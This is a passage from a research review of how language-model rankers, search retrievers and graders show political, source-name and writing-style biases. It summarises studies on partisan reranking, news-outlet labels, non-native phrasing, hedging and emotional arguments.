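Ghasemian and colleagues measured how often a video that shared the viewer's political leaning ranked above one that didn't. This happened 50% of the time in YouTube's own order, the same as chance, and 59% to 71% of the time after language models reranked the list. The models were instructed only to match the viewer's history, with no mention of politics. A simple comparison of embeddings, with no language model involved, reached 69%, so the effect does not depend on a chatbot's opinions. Texts from one political camp resemble each other, so any ranker that ranks by similarity to the viewer's history will also favor the viewer's camp.

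In a further test, the researchers built artificial viewing histories and kept the topic constant. For viewers with a strongly right-wing history, strongly right-wing videos had a 52% to 89% probability of ranking above the others, depending on the model and topic, compared with 25% to 49% for strongly left-wing videos. For viewers with a strongly left-wing history, the probabilities were 63% to 84% for left-wing videos and 22% to 45% for right-wing ones.

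The models thus favoured the viewer's side whether the viewer leaned left or right, with no obvious extra help for the left. This doesn't contradict the Twitter/X result, because every request included a history that pointed to one side. It suggests that a personalised ranker's default lean may matter less than the viewer's.

GPT-5.6 Sol also refused 590 of 600 requests when explicitly told to emphasise partisan content. Yet when told only to match the viewer's history, it too ranked videos from the viewer's side higher.

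### The wording of a search

A question can reveal a user's political leaning even when a search engine has no other information about them. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes what a search returns. The study used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources and some from the centre. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same aspect of the same story, but one was worded as a left-leaning reader might ask it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. For example, one question about a $10.10 minimum wage asked whether it was a fair way to reduce inequality, and another asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

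The researchers compared five retrievers that use embeddings with BM25, the word-matching formula. For each question, they subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. With all six methods, right-leaning wording produced a more right-leaning list than left-leaning wording did. The average gap between the two wordings was small, from 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the measure by 0.2, so the largest gap equals one such replacement in every four or five pairs of searches, and the smallest equals about one in nine.

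Real questions from two political forums on Reddit gave larger gaps, from 0.069 to 0.195, when the researchers counted only relevant articles. But liberals and conservatives on these forums also ask about different subjects, and most of the lists contained no relevant article. The wording may therefore cause only part of this difference.

Some of the effect comes from good search. A person who asks about job losses should get articles about job losses, and right-leaning outlets may publish more of them. Tang and colleagues adjusted statistically for each side's typical vocabulary and found that most of the gap in the paired questions remained. The adjustment removes the influence of partisan words, but the two questions in a pair still differ in meaning.

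The study covers only the first step of a search, before any language model reranks the results, but the effect can still shape the later steps. Someone who asks "Would banning bottled water cut plastic waste?" will probably get mostly arguments like A, and someone who asks whether a ban would leave flooded towns without safe water will get arguments like C. Even a reranker that treated both sides equally would then give these two readers different lists.

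### Training as a possible cause

If rankers do favour left-leaning texts, the preference may come from how companies train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers in place of a human judge. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well, so it may pick up any political preference in the scores.

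Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three publicly available reward models for a preference for one political side. They used 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 had written the statements, with instructions to keep style and length similar. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The difference was especially large for climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

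The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using general facts from which they had removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher. The researchers checked whether simple word patterns could explain this, such as more negations in both false and right-leaning statements. These patterns were a likely explanation for one of the four sets of facts but not for the other three.

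These results share a weakness. If GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning statements more carefully or convincingly, a reward model could prefer them for their quality rather than their viewpoint. The results also come from old models.

Some later evidence supports the idea that training after the first stage moves chatbots to the left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites 2025 work by Faulborn and colleagues in which models began near the political centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions.

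These studies measured how models score or write statements, and none tested whether the preference affects a ranking. The Twitter/X results also fit poorly with a fixed bonus for left-leaning texts, which should have appeared under every instruction. The left's advantage vanished when the researchers asked for posts that would go viral. A preference from training could still play a part if some instructions override it.

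### A lean towards "yes"

Another possible explanation is that a model may tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, whether the proposal comes from the left or the right. Such a model would favour arguments for a ban when asked "Should bottled water be banned?" and arguments against it when asked "Should bottled water stay on sale?" Many questions in political debates propose a reform, so this tendency could easily look like a preference for reformers.

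In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, worded each one neutrally, and asked models to choose between two positions. The five models they tested on the full set gave more "pro" than "con" answers on most of the issues, from 57.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. With about a hundred issues, a result of 57.7% could be chance. More importantly, the "pro" side was whichever side the website had put first, and some of these positions are simply popular. Showing that a model agrees for the sake of agreeing would require reversing each question and checking whether the model switches sides.

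Two studies from 2026 found conflicting results. In one, Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and asked them to vote. Grok 4.20 voted No on 94% of them and Mistral Large on 83%, with little difference between progressive and conservative proposals. The other six models analysed showed no significant tendency either way.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for essays, speeches and other texts on 107 Swedish policy proposals. When the request didn't specify a side, no model wrote mostly negative texts on any proposal. A later version of Grok, 4.3, wrote purely supportive texts more than half the time on 50 of the proposals.

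The Swedish result is easily explained by the wording of the request. The paper's example of a neutral request asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which calls for a supportive essay. Grok's opposite behaviour in the two studies suggests that a lean towards "yes" or "no" depends heavily on the task. A ranker therefore has to be tested on rankings to find out whether it has such a lean, and in which direction.

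### What chatbots write and what they select

Tests of what chatbots write are far more common than tests of what they select. In mid-2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, and even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers market as conservative, leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both political perspectives in 93% of cases. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan summary, likewise reports that ChatGPT presented left-leaning arguments more often than the other chatbots did.

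In the Swedish study, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT was the most balanced of the six models and wrote mainly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Both results can be correct, because the studies differed in language, tasks and possibly model version. A statement like "ChatGPT leans left" therefore means little without a description of the test.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The study's press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), describes most of the models as close to the middle of Swedish politics and singles out Grok for its texts on migration,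 crime and gender. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok scored −0.46 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), while the other models averaged +0.83.

The distances to the parties can be misleading. A neutral text scores 0, but the parties' positions can only be −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore be closest to the party with the most moderate positions, even though it never took that party's side. A model can also end up in the middle if its texts strongly support left-wing proposals on some issues and right-wing proposals on others. A language model classified all the texts, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its classifications against human judgements.

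Barmettler shows that the same models' answers can be closest to different Swiss parties on different tests. On a questionnaire for Swiss voters, the models' answers agreed most with left-wing parties and steadily less with those further to the right. On the 48 referenda, most models' answers agreed most with the centre parties. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side its answers favoured in the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

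Memorization may account for part of the centrist result. The referenda took place between March 2021 and March 2026, and newspapers reported all the outcomes, so GPT-5.4 may have learned some of them during training. Its votes matched those of the Swiss majority in 47 of 48 cases, including 12 of the 13 closest, where a good guess should often fail. If the centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that had memorized the results would look centrist whatever its own leaning.

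When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the texts it selects affect what it writes. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it sided with the critics every time. After they added a single argument in favour, it sided with the critics in 6.7% of its answers. Most cases were less extreme, but eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single opposing argument moved the answers by more than 50 points.

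The same experiments give a reason not to rely on a chatbot's reluctance to state opinions. When asked about gun control with no arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side 83% of the time. When the prompt contained arguments, even an equal number for each side, it stopped refusing. A ranker always has other people's texts in its prompt, as this model did when it stopped refusing.

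## The effect of a source's name

Pagan and colleagues gave their models posts without author names. News articles and search results usually have a name attached when a model ranks them, and the name can change the ranking even when the text stays the same.

### Separating a text from its label

A researcher can measure the effect of a source's name by showing a model the same texts with no sources, with their true sources, and with the sources swapped. Suppose argument A comes from a famous newspaper and argument C from an unknown website, and a model chooses between them 100 times in each condition. It picks A 60 times without labels, 80 times with the true labels, and 40 times with the labels swapped. The two labelled conditions also average 60, so the model has a mild preference for A's text. The newspaper's name adds 20 choices to whichever argument carries it.

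The researcher needed the swap to tell whether the newspaper's name helps any text or only one that suits it. If the model had still picked A 60 times after the swap, the name would have helped A but not C.

A model may still identify an article's source when the label is hidden, either from the outlet's house style or because the article was in its training data.

### Twelve models and sixty outlets

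Khan and colleagues first tested source names on 25 pairs of short news stories. ChatGPT-4o wrote both stories in a pair from the same one-line topic, so they covered the same event in different words. The researchers labelled them with the names of 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right, and asked twelve models which story they would publish. They also asked the models, without showing them any stories, which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards.

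The table gives the standard deviation of the percentage of comparisons each outlet won, which measures how far apart the outlets were. A model with no preference would score 0, and a model that always chose the higher outlet in a fixed ranking would score about 29.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Asked about outlets directly | Choosing between stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 28.7 | 21.1 |
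| GPT-4.1-Nano | unknown | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4 | 14.7 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 3.8 | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | unknown | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.0 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | about 8 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.2 | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | about 8 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

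When asked directly, eight of the twelve models came within two points of a strict order. Their preferences weakened when they had stories to read, but most were still strong. The models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in similar orders.

Khan and colleagues conclude that smaller models have weaker preferences. This fits the Llama and Qwen models, but Mistral-Nemo had a weaker preference than the smaller Ministral-8B, and Phi-4-Mini's preference was close in strength to Phi-4's, though it is about a quarter of the size. Training also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.0 and DeepSeek-Llama, the same model trained further on the output of a reasoning model, scored 4.1. A low score doesn't prove that a model judged the stories by their content, because the researchers balanced the order of the stories, and a model that always picked the first one would also score close to 0.

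### Real articles with swapped names

The second test used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from the left, centre and right. For each of 3,855 events, a model received one article from each side and had to choose one for publication by journalistic standards. The researchers repeated this under six conditions:

- no source names;
- the true names;
- the true names, with an instruction not to be swayed by preconceptions about outlets;
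- names swapped between the left and right articles;
- names swapped between the left and centre articles;
- names swapped between the centre and right articles.

Most of the models favoured left-leaning and centre outlets. Some of the skew against right-leaning articles appeared even without source names, and adding the true names increased it. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, and they would choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centre outlet. Smaller models in the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families chose more evenly. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues) also found, in a separate test on news articles from 2024, that language models consistently tended to cite left-leaning sources.

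The instruction told the models not to be swayed and to "focus solely on the quality of the article", including whether it gave a rounded view and backed up its claims. This did little to reduce the skew, and in some cases the preference for the left and centre grew. The models do not ignore instructions in general. When Khan and colleagues had models choose between Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest in 48.4% of cases without guidance and in 70% when told to put price first.

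It may be easier for a model to give more weight to a stated fact, such as a price, than to disregard a name. If a famous name makes the article seem more balanced, an instruction to judge only the article won't remove the effect. The prompt also asked for an "unbiased" article, and an outlet's reputation is some evidence that its articles are unbiased. Khan and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

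Researchers tested whether outlets rank higher when they often appear in training data alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". In ten large text collections, Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. These counts don't separate praise from criticism, so the models may still have learned the outlets' reputations from these texts.

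### Nationality and personal names

A source label can also name a person or a country. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, from vaccine mandates to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the other nine attributed the statement to a person, a person from the US, France or China, or a language model.

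When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. The largest drop was 6.2 percentage points, in DeepSeek, a Chinese model. On politics and international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. Because agreement started so high, a label could lower a score much more than it could raise it.

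Germani and Spitale infer that the models compare a statement with the view expected from someone of the author's nationality, and the models' explanations suggest this rather than a general distrust of Chinese authors. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the case was attributed to an American. DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements on the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese people.

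A ranker that used such scores would penalise people who disagree with their own government. For example, it would rank a Chinese critic's argument below the same argument from an anonymous author. But the experiment measured agreement, and a model ranking arguments by usefulness may treat nationality differently.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, ran a preregistered test on much newer models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model rated the writing quality of four documents by Popov from 0 to 10. The text of each document stayed the same, but its filename named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or no author. The experiment repeated each combination of model, document and filename 152 times, producing 10,944 scores.

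The average effects were small. Compared with a file from Sergey or with no named author, GPT scored a file labelled with a chatbot's name 0.09 points lower and Gemini scored it 0.20 lower, but Claude scored it 0.12 higher. Claude and Gemini scored a file from Chen 0.05 points lower than the same file from Sergey, and GPT scored the two the same. This doesn't contradict Germani and Spitale, because a surname on a document about chess or economics is weak evidence of a particular political view.

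The effects on single documents can be larger than the averages. Gemini scored one document 0.24 points higher under the name Chen than under Sergey, and another 0.35 points lower. The filename changed Claude's average score for one document by up to 0.85 points, while its scores for the best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart. Even an effect of 0.1 points can reverse the order of two texts with nearly equal scores, and such close scores are common when a ranker sorts many decent arguments.

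Popov then repeated the test with 90 texts written by language models. All three models scored files with a chatbot's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a human name. For GPT and Gemini, a little over 60% of the variation caused by labels was the same from text to text. For Claude it was about 18%, so a test that reports only Claude's average label effect misses most of the labels' effect on its scores. In both experiments, the models rated only writing quality, and many of the texts were on topics unrelated to political disputes, such as chess and coffee. Labels may have more or less influence when a model ranks arguments on a disputed question.

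### When a preference for a source is justified

The main reply to these findings is that a source's record is evidence about whether its claims are true. Argument B says that bottled water is often no better than tap water, and most readers can't check this. If 95% of one outlet's factual claims are accurate and 80% of another's are, a sensible reader will trust the claim more when it comes from the first, even if both print the same words. A ranker that did the same would help the reader. Khan and colleagues accept that source preferences may help people find good sources, but take no position on whether the preferences they measured are desirable.

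The reply is stronger for news than for arguments. C's point, that a ban would remove bottled water when the taps fail, depends mostly on reasoning the reader can follow. A famous name adds little to it, so a ranker that moves C up because of the name ranks the arguments less well for the reader.

Some of the models' preferences follow expertise. In a test with research papers, models chose the one labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it saw the service's name, but in only 53% when it saw the service's X handle. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age in years and its founding date, although the two give the same information.

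The preference for left-leaning and centre outlets is harder to interpret because Khan and colleagues did not measure the outlets' accuracy. The left-leaning group included the *New York Times* and NPR, and the right-leaning group included Breitbart and *The Epoch Times*, so a model could favour the first group because of its reporting record, its politics or both.

Two comparisons would help separate the effect of an outlet's accuracy from the effect of its political leaning. The first puts the names of two outlets with the same leaning but different accuracy on the same text. The second does this with two outlets that are equally accurate but lean in opposite directions. A model that relies on accuracy should prefer the more accurate outlet in the first comparison and show no consistent preference in the second. A model that relies on leaning should show a consistent preference only in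 the second. If both matter, a regression on many outlets can estimate the weight of each, provided the sample includes accurate and inaccurate outlets on both sides. The accuracy scores must also come from checks of specific claims, because a general reputation score may reflect the raters' views of the outlet's politics.

A ranker that judges sources by their accuracy can still give that accuracy too much weight. If two texts are identical, even a tiny difference in reliability is reason enough to pick the more reliable source every time, so a near-strict order of outlets isn't irrational in itself. But that difference should rarely outweigh a better argument when the texts differ. The AllSides swaps are more worrying than the scores in the table because the ranker had to weigh the names against real differences between articles.

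Another approach is to use invented sources, which have no record and no known politics. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) uses them to study which source a model favors when two texts in its prompt contradict each other. Any preference must then come from the kind of source or from details in the label.

Credibility scores alone can't show whether chatbots favor sources with a particular political lean. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports on a study in which nearly 99% of the sources that chatbots cited were "Generally Credible" according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The sources still leaned left overall, even without PolitiFact, the fact-checking site the chatbots cited most. The researchers could not say whether this came from the models, their search tools or the supply of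 sources. Finding out would require knowing which credible right-leaning sources were available but left out.

### Poor sources that look like local news

Models that relied on a source's record should also rank sources with a bad record, or none, lower. In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how chatbots handle "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. The analysts asked seven chatbots questions about candidates and issues in the midterm elections, based on recent coverage by six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one mentioned that such a source was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the text cited only pink slime sites, although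 the list of sources at the end included other kinds.

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the differences between them are uncertain. ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts note that the left-leaning sites published far more often, which may explain the gap better than political bias in the chatbots.

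The 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general, because the analysts chose subjects that the sites had covered. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT used such sites in its answers about key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test. One of the sites, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

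The Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence their answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers and Copilot in 75%, according to the results quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

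These results can be reconciled with the strong preference for famous outlets that Khan and colleagues found, because that preference is of little use when every name is unfamiliar, as in many local races. The name may then be the only clue, and it can mislead. According to Novaknown, a partisan group runs *The Alaska Independent*, which has no connection with the *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet. Khan and colleagues warn that models link names that look alike, which could help impersonators.

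The audits also can't show whether the language model or the search step is at fault. If a search about a House race returns little besides partisan sites, even a careful model has few other sources to cite, though it could still warn the reader. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that chatbots failed less often than search engines, and that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them. To find the fault, researchers would need to have a model choose from a fixed pool containing a pink slime article and a genuine local report on the same race, then repeat the test with the outlets' names swapped.

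## Preferences for ways of writing

A ranker may place one text above another for its wording alone, even when no text in the pool carries a source label. Testing for this requires matched pairs, which make the same argument in different styles, such as argument D about the cola and its formal version. Researchers now mostly use a language model to write the second version. The test depends on the quality of that rewrite, because a formal version that also makes the point clearer may deserve its higher rank.

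### Informal and non-native phrasing

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 essay questions on social issues, 20 mathematics problems and 20 programming tasks. They made three altered versions of each answer: one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all the versions from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed the models in the prompt not to take off points for grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

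With essays, the models took off points anyway. Llama took off an average of 1.35 points for non-native phrasing, and Qwen took off 0.90. They took off 1.90 and 1.20 for informal language, and 0.60 and 0.30 for grammar mistakes. The penalties also varied little from essay to essay. The published averages and effect sizes imply that Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing, and that Llama took exactly two points off at least 16 of the 20 informal ones. If the models had taken off points only because the rewriting damaged the reasoning in some essays, the penalties should have varied more.

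In mathematics and programming, the same changes barely lowered grades, and only one of the twelve combinations of model, subject and alteration produced a significant penalty. A model can check that x = 4 however the student phrases it, but it has no such check for an essay, so style may influence the grade more. Ranking arguments is much more like grading essays than grading equations. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that models associate informal language with poor content because they learned mostly from formal texts, but the researchers did not test this.

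*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails by real learners of Japanese rather than imitations, such as requests for a deadline extension, and paired each with a version rewritten by native speakers. Six models read 145 pairs, one email at a time, and rated the writers on a five-point scale for fluency, status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (whether the writer seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate).

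All six models rated the learners lower on fluency, status and solidarity. The lower fluency scores are unsurprising and arguably not a bias, since the learners' Japanese was less fluent. The status scores are more troubling. GPT-5.4 rated the learners 0.62 points lower on status, slightly more than the 0.57 points for Japanese readers. On solidarity, the models marked the learners down less than people did, with a largest gap of 0.38 points compared with 0.49. The models also rated learners differently depending on their first language, which the human readers did not do to any significant degree.

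The models lowered their ratings of the learners' competence, but the models' comments on the emails often mentioned language and hardly ever competence, so asking for their reasons would not have exposed the problem.

The newest and largest of these experiments found no penalty for non-native English. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one with features of native or non-native English. Six other models reviewed the versions separately and scored them from 1 to 10. The average scores were nearly identical, and no reviewer significantly favoured either version.

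To check whether the two versions were too similar for the models to tell apart, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. Those three then scored the native version higher 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as they scored the non-native version higher. So the models could detect the difference, but without the instruction it mostly didn't affect their scores.

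The three results are compatible because "non-native" means something different in each. The rewritten papers were grammatical and fit for publication, but had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences. The essays had misused articles and literal translations, and the emails contained learners' actual writing. On this evidence, models penalise visible errors and slang but not plain, correct English. The peer-review experiment also used newer models than the essay study, so improvements in the models may explain part of the difference. Running the essays through the newer models would show whether they do.

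When a model ranks arguments, D, with its "cant" and two question marks, is at more risk of being ranked low for how it is written than a plain but correct sentence by a non-native speaker. Telling the model to ignore style won't reliably prevent this, at least with models like the two that graded the essays.

A reader's dialect can also affect which arguments are retrieved, before any are ranked. Tang and colleagues tested six retrievers on health questions written in mainstream English and in African American Language, a dialect many Black Americans speak. All six placed the right answer lower when the question was in the dialect. A language model wrote the dialect versions, and the researchers think the noise it added inflated this gap. With real questions from different groups of patients, the gap was about 1.7 times as large, but those questions also differed in content.

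### Confidence

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of the 504 papers in a more confident and a less confident tone. The results were very different from those for native phrasing. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version scored higher, and the rest were ties.

| Reviewer | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Less confident higher |
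|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma3 | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
| GLM4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

All six reviewers significantly favoured the confident version, preferring it 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the less confident one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.0% of papers above the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the less confident one. Tone also had more effect than phrasing. In a smaller sample that combined the two features, Claude scored the confident non-native version higher for 24% of papers and the less confident native version higher for 4%.

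Follow-up tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that this is mainly a penalty for hedging, the use of words such as "may" and "appears", although the researchers describe it as a reward for confident rhetoric. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8 and the less confident versions had 13.6, so only the less confident versions departed far from normal academic prose. All six reviewers scored the less confident versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models in that test. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" had a significant effect only with Claude.

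Evidence from real disputes fits this reading. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changed their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view. Replies with more emphatic words, such as "certainly" and "nothing", were slightly more likely to have persuaded people, but these words made no significant difference to the models' verdicts. The researchers did not count hedges, which seemed to have the strongest effect in the papers, so that effect remains untested on arguments.

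It is also hard to say how much of the penalty is unfair, because hedging can weaken a claim. "Many of these bottles may become waste fairly quickly" is a weaker claim than Argument A's original, that most bottles become waste within minutes, and a reader can reasonably find it less impressive. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the scope or evidence of any claim, but the heavily hedged versions still scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Part of the penalty may therefore reflect weaker claims.

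Authors choose their own tone. Two people might have the same evidence, yet one writes "will" and the other "may", and nothing in the text shows which of them is better calibrated. A ranker that takes tone at face value places the careful author below the careless one.

### Emotion

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) tested the effect of emotion using 250 pairs of real political arguments in English and German, taken from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and an existing research collection. The arguments in each pair took the same side of the same question, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional. Human raters judged that the rewriting barely changed the content, scoring its similarity to the original at 4.5 out of 5.

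People and eleven language models compared the arguments in each original pair, then compared them again after one or both had been rewritten to change the emotion. People found the same argument more convincing both times in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the set of arguments (there were five), and the models did so in roughly 48% to 68%, depending on the model. Emotion seems to matter less to most of these models than hedging did to the peer reviewers, though the two experiments measured different things.

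Chen and Eger also report that emotion helped more often than it hurt, both for people judging political debates and for all but one of the models. This is less certain because they counted any later change of verdict as evidence that emotion helps if the judge first preferred the emotional argument, and as evidence that it hurts if the judge first preferred the calm one. Suppose a judge first prefers the emotional argument in 60% of pairs, then changes 30% of all verdicts at random. Emotion would appear to help in 18% of cases and hurt in 12%, although it had no effect. The gap for political debates averaged 8 points, so such random changes could account for much of it.

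In one of the German collections, which covers health, law, finance and politics, people's verdicts showed the opposite pattern. Emotion appeared to hurt in 30% of cases and help in 14%. The researchers suggest that these topics call for facts. The prompt could also change how models judged emotion. When it included an example answer that mentioned a logical fallacy, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model treated emotion as a weakness more often than as a strength.

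Even where the totals for people and models were similar, the models were poor at predicting which arguments people would find more convincing. They scored between 0.32 and 0.49 on that task, while guessing among the three possible answers would score about 0.33. Chen and colleagues also found that, on ChangeMyView, models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience.

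### Relevance to the question

An older, widely cited result seems to contradict all of this. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) concluded that models largely ignore style and rely on how closely a text matches the question. They collected web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and had it answer from these alone. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

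The win rate correlated strongly with similarity to the question for every model except GPT-4. It did not correlate with readability or variety of vocabulary. The researchers then edited the passages and compared the effect with that of a harmless change, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, made no difference to the win rate or lowered it. Starting the passage with a statement that it was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

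Unlike a ranker, the model in this experiment only had to answer the question and never had to judge the passages. When Wan and colleagues asked models directly how convincing a passage was, the ratings bore little relation to its win rate. A ranker is asked to judge directly, so its preferences could differ from those that showed up in the answers. The experiment also used early models, such as Llama 2 and the first Claude Instant. Triedman and Shmatikov add that the wording of the prompts may have pushed the models towards one answer. They also cite work by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics and quotations to a text did raise its place in search results produced with a language model.

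The ChangeMyView study is the closest to a repeat with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and it supports half of the conclusion. The models favoured replies that shared more vocabulary with the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new. But style also mattered. Length was the strongest predictor of a favourable verdict, as it was for people, and links helped too. Formatting such as bullet points had almost the same estimated effect for models and people (odds ratios of 1.05 and 1.06), although the researchers say it sways models more. These are correlations in unedited replies, and a longer reply may simply contain a better argument.

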